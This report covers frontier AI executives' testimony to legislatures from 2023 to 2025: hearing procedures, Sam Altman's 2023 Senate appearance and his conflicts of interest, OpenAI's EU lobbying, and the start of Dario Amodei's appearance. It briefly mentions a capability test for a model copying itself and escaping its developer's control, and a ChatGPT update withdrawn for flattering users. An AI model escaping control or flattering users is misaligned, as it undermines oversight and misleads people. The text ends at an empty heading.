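# Testimony by frontier AI company leaders and researchers to Congress and parliaments, 2023–2025

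## How legislatures take evidence and why they called AI companies

Between 2023 and 2025, legislative committees in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia heard from *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models or supply the chips and computing needed to train them. The committees were deciding whether and how to regulate AI. The witnesses were executives and researchers from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude, a competing chatbot), Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia (the leading designer of AI chips). What witnesses tell a committee, in writing or in answer to questions, is called *testimony* in Congress and *evidence* in Westminster-style parliaments.

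### A hearing in Congress

Witnesses testify to a committee of Congress by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may decide to invite only one side. If most of the minority party's members on the committee ask, the minority can call its own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the House version of this right as a "backstop" that members rarely invoke, because the parties usually negotiate the witness list beforehand. Committees also sometimes invite celebrities to attract press coverage, and by 2023 the head of the company behind ChatGPT was a celebrity.

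Most people accept an invitation to testify, since it gives them a public platform. If someone declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Anyone who defies a subpoena can be held in contempt of Congress. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) describes the contempt power as a way to force compliance or punish refusal. Committees use subpoenas mostly in investigations, and less when they are collecting ideas for a law.

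Witnesses file a written statement before they testify. Senate rules require it at least one day before the hearing, and individual committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to a second guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. At the hearing, witnesses give only a short summary. The early deadline gives staff time to read the statement and draft questions for their members, so a company's own text is often the starting point for its questioning.

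The House also has a disclosure rule known as "truth in testimony". Witnesses from outside government must provide a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts and any foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or their organisation received in the previous 36 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The form has no line for shares or expected profits, so it shows that an AI executive has a stake in the rules but not how large it is.

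Any senator may administer an oath, but most committees seldom swear in witnesses at hearings on legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee does so by custom. Its printed hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, telling witnesses about the custom in May 2023 before swearing them in. Some House committees have the same tradition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

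Perjury requires an oath, but the Congressional Research Service (2007) notes that prosecutors can potentially charge a witness who misleads a committee under two other federal statutes that don't require one, on false statements and on obstructing a committee's proceedings. A bigger limit on prosecution is that all these laws concern false statements of fact. Much of what AI executives told Congress was forecast or opinion, such as what AI models will do in three years or whether the government should license them, and such claims are very hard to prove false.

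Every member of a House committee may question each witness for five minutes. The Senate has no general limit, but several of its committees have set their own, in some cases also five minutes. Members usually alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees follow an "early bird" rule and call on members in order of arrival. A House committee can also let selected members, or its staff, question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total divided equally between the parties. Under the ordinary rule, the five minutes include the witness's answers, so a member has time for perhaps two or three exchanges on a technical point, and the next member may well change the subject.

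Some of the detail comes after the hearing, when members send a witness written *questions for the record*, which the committee prints with the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions from four senators this way after the May 2023 hearing. The printed record of that hearing also contains letters from people and organisations who did not testify, including the trade group Chamber of Progress, the AI developer Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. One report from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200 of its pages.

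A congressional committee does not have to write a report after a hearing, and the executive branch does not have to respond. But the members who ask the questions can also draft bills and vote on them.

### A select committee inquiry in the United Kingdom

British select committees are made up of backbenchers (legislators who hold no government post) from several parties. Most examine policy and do not write law. House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses describes how an inquiry usually runs. The committee chooses a topic and publishes a call for evidence, to which anyone may respond in writing. Members use the submissions to choose witnesses and prepare questions. Staff tell witnesses informally beforehand what the committee is likely to ask. Oral sessions usually last up to two hours and generally have no opening statements. Afterwards, the committee usually publishes a report with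 recommendations.

A UK select committee cannot make anyone act on its recommendations. The government has to reply, nominally within two months, but it often takes longer, according to *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A company's influence is easier to trace here than in Congress, because the committee's report cites its evidence in footnotes and the government then has to put its position on the recommendations in writing.

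An organisation usually chooses who will represent it, though a committee may ask for a particular person. In September 2026, for example, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI security. The witness list in its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) has policy heads from three of them and a senior director from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no chief executives. The committee still set the order of witnesses. It heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees first and put their evidence directly to the companies, according to its notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

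Almost all select committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records". If a witness ignores a committee's formal order, the committee can ask the whole House to issue one, and a witness who ignores that too may be in contempt of Parliament. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, the likely penalty is formal admonishment, and Parliament's powers to fine and imprison are theoretical. In *Will they come when you do call for them?*, the retired Commons clerk Paul Evans (2021) described the problem as Parliament claiming unlimited powers over anyone within its jurisdiction but having no means of enforcing that claim.

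His main example is Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. In 2018 Cummings refused a committee's order to appear, then refused an order from the House, the first of its kind in nearly a century. The House admonished him in April 2019. Less than four months later he was the Prime Minister's chief political adviser. Malcolm Jack, a former Clerk of the House, told a UK Parliament committee that the prospect of admonishment was "not something that frightens people any longer". The Commons Privileges Committee later drafted a bill to make ignoring a summons a crime, and left the House to decide on it. Evans names Australia, New Zealand and Ireland among the countries that have put such powers into statute.

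Penalties for lying are no stronger. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt. In 2012 a committee reported that witnesses from the newspaper publisher News International had lied to its 2009–10 inquiry into phone-hacking, and the House admonished two of them four years later. A witness who lies on oath commits perjury, but select committees rarely use the oath, and when Evans wrote, prosecutors had never brought such a charge. Parliamentary privilege also prevents anyone from using witnesses' formal evidence against them in civil or criminal proceedings.

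All this assumes the witness is in the country. In 2018 a Commons committee investigating disinformation repeatedly asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to appear. Its chair, Damian Collins, conceded in a letter that Zuckerberg did not normally come under Parliament's jurisdiction but would "the next time he enters the country", as The Independent's *UK parliament will issue Mark Zuckerberg with formal summons* reported. Zuckerberg never came, and the committee could do little more than criticise him. Its final report accused him of showing contempt for Parliament, according to Computer Weekly.

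The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most of the firms behind the most advanced AI models are also outside the UK's jurisdiction, with headquarters in the United States or China. A committee that wants to hear from their leaders relies on the companies' goodwill and concern for their reputations. It can embarrass a company that stays away, but the company can avoid most of that embarrassment by sending a well-briefed policy director instead of its leader.

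### Why committees called AI companies in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Before these releases, few legislators had reason to question an AI company in public. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

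Legislators were also influenced by their experience with social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said at the same hearing, and he wanted rules for AI before the risks became real. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, pointed to four bills on the abuse of children online that the committee had approved the week before. He said the issue had gone almost two decades without attention. Both men concluded that Congress should start early on AI, which meant holding hearings while the companies were still the main source of information about their own products.

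Legislatures had little technical expertise of their own. Durbin told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress was "not designed" for rapid technological change, and that the founders had meant the Senate to slow things down. Committee staff write members' questions on dozens of subjects and cannot know a company's unreleased models as well as its engineers do. British select committees can appoint specialist advisers, often academics, who help with the science but not with a company's private test results. Blumenthal gave another reason for inviting Altman in particular, saying he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". Altman's warnings about his own industry made him an attractive witness for a committee that wanted to regulate it.

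The people who knew most about the models had a conflict of interest because they worked for, and often owned part of, the companies that any new rules would bind, help or shield from competitors. Even sincere, well-informed testimony from them could push towards *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control.

### The kinds of rule in dispute

*Licensing* was the most ambitious idea. It requires a company to get a regulator's permission to develop or release certain models, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. This lets a government stop a product before it does harm. It also favours companies that can afford the lawyers and paperwork, so a large developer's support for licensing could reflect public spirit or self-interest.

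*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Nearly everyone can agree to testing in principle, but people disagree about who should run the tests and whether a bad result should block the release. These disagreements have continued. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, the first of which was whether developers should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

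A rule with a *compute threshold* covers any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This is useful because a developer can calculate a model's total before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But training methods improve, so a later model below the threshold may perform as well as one that was above it when legislators set it.

*Transparency* rules require companies to tell regulators or the public about matters such as known risks and safety incidents. Blumenthal's opening list in 2023 included disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers and "scorecards and nutrition labels". Such rules cost companies relatively little and do not forbid anything by themselves, though courts and journalists can use the information disclosed.

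*Liability* determines who pays after harm occurs. In the United States, the argument starts from Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Blumenthal cited it as a past mistake and thought making companies answer for their decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all". A related proposal is a *private right of action*, a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue, so that enforcement does not depend on a government agency having the time or the will.

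The last two kinds of rule concern jurisdiction and trade. *Pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company facing many different state rules has an obvious reason to want pre-emption, but its effect depends heavily on whether Congress replaces those rules with a federal standard or only removes them. *Export controls* are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips to China. Companies' interests differ on these controls because a chip designer loses customers, while a model developer may benefit if a foreign rival is short of chips.

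Legislators can combine most of these. A bill might require a licence only above a compute threshold and make testing a condition of getting one, so two witnesses who both "support regulation" may have very different bills in mind.

### Three questions for each appearance

An account of any of these appearances should start with what the witness proposed. Calling for "regulation" commits a company to almost nothing, whereas legislators can write a specific proposal into a bill, such as an agency with the power to revoke a licence, and opponents can argue against it.

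Members could press the witness for specifics and put contrary evidence to the company, or they could ask the company to design the rules for them. They could also send written questions, which gave them more room than oral questioning and gave witnesses time to check their answers.

The third question, what followed in law or policy, is the hardest to answer. A statute may resemble a company's testimony without having been influenced by it, because academics, officials and other firms were often already discussing the same idea. A committee report that cites the witness, or a bill whose sponsor credits the hearing, is better evidence of influence than the order of events.

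## Sam Altman before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Senator Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM, which sells AI to businesses and has no consumer chatbot. The third witness was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the technology. Thirteen senators, four of them from outside the subcommittee, took part in the hearing, which lasted almost three hours.

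Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of his voice. The cloning software had been trained on his floor speeches. He was impressed, but he asked what would have happened if ChatGPT had written an endorsement of Ukraine surrendering.

### Altman's proposal

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. In his longer written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he wrote "licensing or registration". Registration is the weaker requirement, because it only means telling the government about a model. He also asked in the written statement for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and a process in which experts from many organisations would keep the safety standards up to date. He did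 not mention a new agency in either statement.

Durbin asked which existing agency could respond to the risks the witnesses had described, and Marcus said the United States probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked Altman whether the best way to oversee his products was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one.

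John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the fullest answer. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

Altman said he would first form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke licences. Second, he would create safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Third, he would require independent experts to audit whether models met the standards, so that the company and the agency were not the only judges.

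The three parts depend on each other. An agency needs a standard before it can sensibly grant or revoke a licence, and a developer that marks its own tests has an obvious reason to pass itself. When Graham said that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman replied that this should clearly be part of its powers.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation used in training, though it would have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to set but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman offered two off the cuff: a model that can persuade people or manipulate their behaviour and beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. Several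 later laws adopted training compute as their measure.

The persuasion example shows why capability thresholds are hard to write. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Yet he had already told Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an experiment in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, the persuasion threshold might have covered GPT-4, which Altman plainly did not intend.

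For international oversight, Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Durbin had objected that an American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad. Altman admitted that a call for global rules sounded naive, but argued that the United States could set standards other countries would have to work with, because leading models need large numbers of advanced chips, few competitive chips exist, and the United States has power over the companies that supply them. He told Graham that oversight did not have to come from a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect.

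### The alternatives from IBM and Marcus

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". The law would define high-risk uses, apply the strictest rules to them, and require companies to assess their systems' impact, including by testing for bias. People would also have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. A company using an algorithm in an election, for example, would have to disclose the algorithm's data and how well it performed. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, then a draft, which sorts AI products by risk and bans a few uses.

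Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields and waiting for a new body might delay action on present harms. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said he could not understand this position and interrupted her repeatedly, and she conceded that some AI tools would "potentially" need a licence. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. She answered "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

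Axios (2023) thought OpenAI and IBM differed most clearly on licensing. Hirono made the best argument against IBM's position. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its developer cannot tell from a list of regulated uses what to do. But Montgomery's approach had the advantage of covering a bank or an employer that was already relying on a biased system, while Altman's licence would apply to nobody until a more powerful model was developed.

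Marcus wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Before wide release, a developer would have to make a case that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine that case. He told Kennedy that "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" before a product reaches 100 million people, so a popular chatbot would need review even if it was no more capable than its rivals. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. Marcus also asked for public money for research on making AI trustworthy. Of the three witnesses' proposals, his was the strictest for products then on sale, and he was the only witness who did not represent a large company.

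Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency to regulate AI, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might slow American companies until China or someone else overtook them, and might burden small firms with requirements that "a company like us could handle". He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but "nothing really happens" except that the paperwork keeps small competitors out.

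### Hawley's case for lawsuits

Hawley also expected regulatory capture and concluded that Congress should not rely on an agency at all. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been happening for a hundred years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal private right of action, with class actions allowed, for anyone harmed by generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), including people who had received false medical or election information.

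When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue under existing law, Altman called the question beyond his legal expertise, then agreed that companies needed clear responsibility. He also told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. Later, in an exchange with Hawley, Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI but that no federal statute guaranteed that people could take it to court. Altman said he thought other laws already allowed such suits, and that clearer laws would "definitely" be good.

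Marcus doubted that lawsuits would be enough on their own, because they can take a decade or more and are poorly suited to some harms, such as a foreign campaign that spreads billions of pieces of misinformation with no single victim. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress. "Yes, I do, in some ways," Marcus said. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation changes behaviour well before a verdict. The threat does influence companies that expect to lose, but a claimant would still have to show that a chatbot's answer caused the harm, and nobody at the hearing discussed how to do that.

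### How the senators questioned Altman

Durbin called the hearing historic. He could not recall representatives of large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summarized their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He contrasted them with social media companies, which he thought Congress had left alone. The contrast made the witnesses look better than their proposals alone would have, because there was not yet a draft bill for them to oppose.

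Some of the goodwill dated from before the hearing. Blumenthal mentioned that he had talked to Altman privately, and Booker, who called him "Sam" throughout, recalled an earlier meeting and said that he believed in Altman's values. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, also vouched for him, saying that his sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically." Kennedy went furthest, asking Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the three rules he had listed. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. Letting a company suggest its own regulators is a common route to regulatory capture, but no senator remarked on this.

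Blumenthal missed a chance to press Altman on the most serious risk. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, rather than Blumenthal, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Blumenthal moved on without asking him to name one.

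Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman to commit to not training models on musicians' work without their consent, and he did not do so. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about a crowded polling place and getting one that sent voters to a made-up address. Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus among others, that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal and Booker, both Democrats, dismissed a pause as unrealistic.

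Near the end, Blumenthal said he had heard many industries claim to favour rules and then oppose every particular rule. This time he sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic". But he warned the witnesses that if a new agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

### OpenAI's written answers

*Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman's written answers dated 22 June, is more cautious than his testimony at the hearing. OpenAI still supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements", which it compared to the licences needed in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but only for future generations of the most capable models. The document omits the independent audits and the agency that Altman had put first in his reply to Kennedy. Licensees "could be required" to assess risks before release,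 which would leave the assessment to the company. OpenAI also saw a role for voluntary commitments until new laws took effect. Durbin and Kennedy received the same five paragraphs, although they had worded their questions about what Congress should do differently.

Kennedy also asked Altman in writing for the list of tests he had offered. At the hearing, Altman had spoken of "specific tests that a model has to pass". In reply, he sent the GPT-4 system card (a published account of the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them) and described a process. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI "sometimes" set numerical targets, such as the share of dangerous requests a model must refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough. This may well have been an honest account of the science in 2023, but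 it meant that Altman's proposed licensing scheme depended on pass marks that OpenAI did not have.

The answers are more useful on liability, about which Altman had said little at the hearing except that it needed a new framework. OpenAI proposed that responsibility fall on AI developers, the companies that build on their models, and users, according to the choices each controls. A court would consider whether the developer had set clear rules and reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored or deliberately evaded them. OpenAI warned that strict liability rules would lead companies to restrict what users could do, and that lax ones would let companies profit at society's expense. This kind of framework would give a developer a good defence whenever a user had broken its terms of use.

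Altman's tone on copyright was different in his written answers than at the hearing. He had told Blackburn in person that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used". In writing, he told Tillis that creators could block their work from some sources of training data, but that OpenAI did not believe "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted" as a matter of public policy. By "anyone" he evidently meant AI companies as well as people. He was offering creators a chance to opt out, whereas Blackburn had asked for consent in advance.

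Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, later quoted Altman's original written statement in a letter to him about OpenAI's safety practices. They cited his line that it was "vital" for AI companies to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Legislators can use specific written testimony like this to press a company on its commitments, even when they have passed no law.

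### Altman's equity and other investments

At the end of their exchange about administering the rules, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he did not. He said he was paid enough for health insurance, had "no equity in OpenAI", and was doing the job because he loved it. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman's answer was an issue in a federal trial three years later.

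Altman owned no OpenAI shares directly, and he still owned none in May 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). He came closest to owning some in September 2024. He denied reports that he would receive an enormous grant of shares, as Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (2024), but a few days later Fortune (2024) described a 7 per cent stake, possibly worth more than $10 billion, as still under consideration.

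Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI, which he did not mention to Kennedy. He had a share in an investment made in the company by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had run until 2019. On 22 June he said at a technology conference that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount from it, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's written answers, dated the same day, do not mention the interest, although no senator had asked about it. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* adds that he later told the journalist Bari Weiss he had also held an indirect stake through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia, but had since sold it.

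The trial came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-founder and largest early donor, who accused Altman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 Altman confirmed in court that he had the Y Combinator interest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, Tech Brew reported. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination. "No equity" was accurate about shares in Altman's own name but did not fully describe what he stood to gain. If the interest was immaterial, he could have disclosed it without harm to himself.

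His investments in companies that deal with OpenAI were a much larger conflict of interest. A document shown at the trial listed nine such companies, in which his holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. According to Reuters, they included $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had agreed to supply OpenAI with energy, and $633 million in Stripe, a payments company. Altman's written statement to the Senate had named Stripe as a user of GPT-4 without mentioning his investment. Nobody asked him about outside investments in 2023, and even the House's disclosure form would not have revealed them.

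Altman testified at the trial that he had been "recused from it on both sides" when Helion and OpenAI made their 2024 agreement, and that OpenAI's board had approved the final terms of a deal with Reddit, another company in which he had invested. The House Oversight Committee (2026) had already written to him on 8 May 2026 to ask for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on how it applied them. The letter cited reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold.

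### Nonprofit control, advertising and engagement

Several senators treated OpenAI's structure as a reason to trust it. Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and praised the limit on investors' returns. Altman's written statement described a charity that "fully controlled" the business, a board with an independent majority, and profit caps backed by "binding legal commitments". Marcus was more skeptical, saying that "missions drift" and that OpenAI was already largely beholden to Microsoft, its main investor.

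In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, so most of the company's future profits will go to other shareholders. The reorganisation also removed the profit caps, the feature that Booker had singled out.

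OpenAI's lawyers told the court in the Musk case that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever, PBS reported. One expert witness testified that most of the comparable nonprofits he had examined had less control over their businesses than OpenAI's nonprofit did, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Another expert, David Schizer, thought the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the business and Microsoft, but John Coates of Harvard Law School disagreed. In his own defence, Altman testified that the nonprofit's stake was worth more than $200 billion, according to askhoma's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, and that nothing else he could have done would have brought a charity so much money.

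Altman was more careful about advertising at the hearing than in writing. He told Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI did not have an advertising business. When Booker asked whether it ever would, he replied, "I wouldn't say never," and said that he preferred subscriptions. In his written answer to Durbin, who had asked about children's mental health, he left out that qualification and wrote, "We do not sell ads". In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company says that it labels the ads, that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it does not sell conversations to advertisers. Altman had not broken a promise, but a senator who read only the written answer could have thought that OpenAI had ruled out advertising on principle.

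He had also said that OpenAI did not try to make people use its products more. "Actually, we'd love it if they'd use it less," he told Hawley, "because we don't have enough GPUs", the chips that run its models. That shortage is temporary, and once a company has more chips and sells advertising, it earns more when people stay longer. Ossoff had warned him about this incentive in connection with children. When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In April 2025, however, it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Relying on such feedback can make a product hard to put down even if the company is not trying to maximise use.

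### The Section 230 bill

On 14 June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, the first bill to come out of the hearing. It addressed Hawley's concern with lawsuits but not Altman's licensing proposal. In their announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), they mentioned the May hearing and said that all three witnesses, including Altman, had agreed that Congress needed to act. Blumenthal called the bill a first step. He and Hawley turned to licensing that September.

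The bill, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), would stop Section 230 from blocking a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". It would keep one protection, for services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It would not create a new right to sue, so someone harmed by a chatbot would still need a claim under another law, such as defamation or product liability. The bill would therefore do much less than Hawley had proposed at the hearing.

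The bill also would not have taken away any protection that OpenAI had claimed. Altman had told Graham that the company was not relying on Section 230, and lawyers already doubted that the law covered text written by an AI model, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). The bill would have settled that doubt, which Marcus had raised at the hearing. The change was potentially bigger for other companies, because the bill's phrase "use or provision" could cover a social media platform with generative AI in its service, even if the company had not built the model.

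That breadth led the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two civil liberties groups, to join the trade group Chamber of Progress and others in opposing the bill in a December 2023 letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Hawley's office recorded in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). The bill went no further, and Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* lists it as introduced only.

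### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

Five weeks after the hearing, Perrigo (2023) showed in Time that OpenAI had been asking European officials for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* drew on documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information law. The draft AI Act placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In a seven-page paper sent that September, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could put the model to high-risk uses.

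In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. OpenAI thought it was enough that another part of the Act required companies to label AI-generated content and tell users when they are dealing with AI. It also asked the Act to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, and to let companies make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

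OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It set fewer requirements for the most powerful ones, which it called foundation models, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. The documents do not show how much OpenAI's paper contributed, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for similar changes.

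OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The dates help its case a little, since it sent the paper before releasing ChatGPT or GPT-4, eight months before Altman's Senate testimony. Altman also supported labelling AI content at the hearing. But that same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

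Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the strict licensing Altman offered in Washington was for models that did not yet exist, while the strict duties OpenAI resisted in Brussels would have applied to models it was already selling. OpenAI argued in Brussels that the law should regulate risky uses and not the general-purpose model, which was close to the argument Montgomery made for IBM while Altman sat next to her. By his next Senate appearance, in May 2025, Altman was warning Congress against rules that would slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported.

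## Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons, July 2023

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman's appearance, Dario Amodei gave Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee a much more specific warning. Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who had co-founded its competitor Anthropic and was Anthropic's chief executive, testified under oath that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. His evidence was a study that Anthropic had run itself and mostly kept secret.

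Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May. The other two witnesses were professors who did not run companies. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. All three witnesses had signed a public statement that May ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the two professors were unlikely to say that Amodei was exaggerating.

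### The forecast

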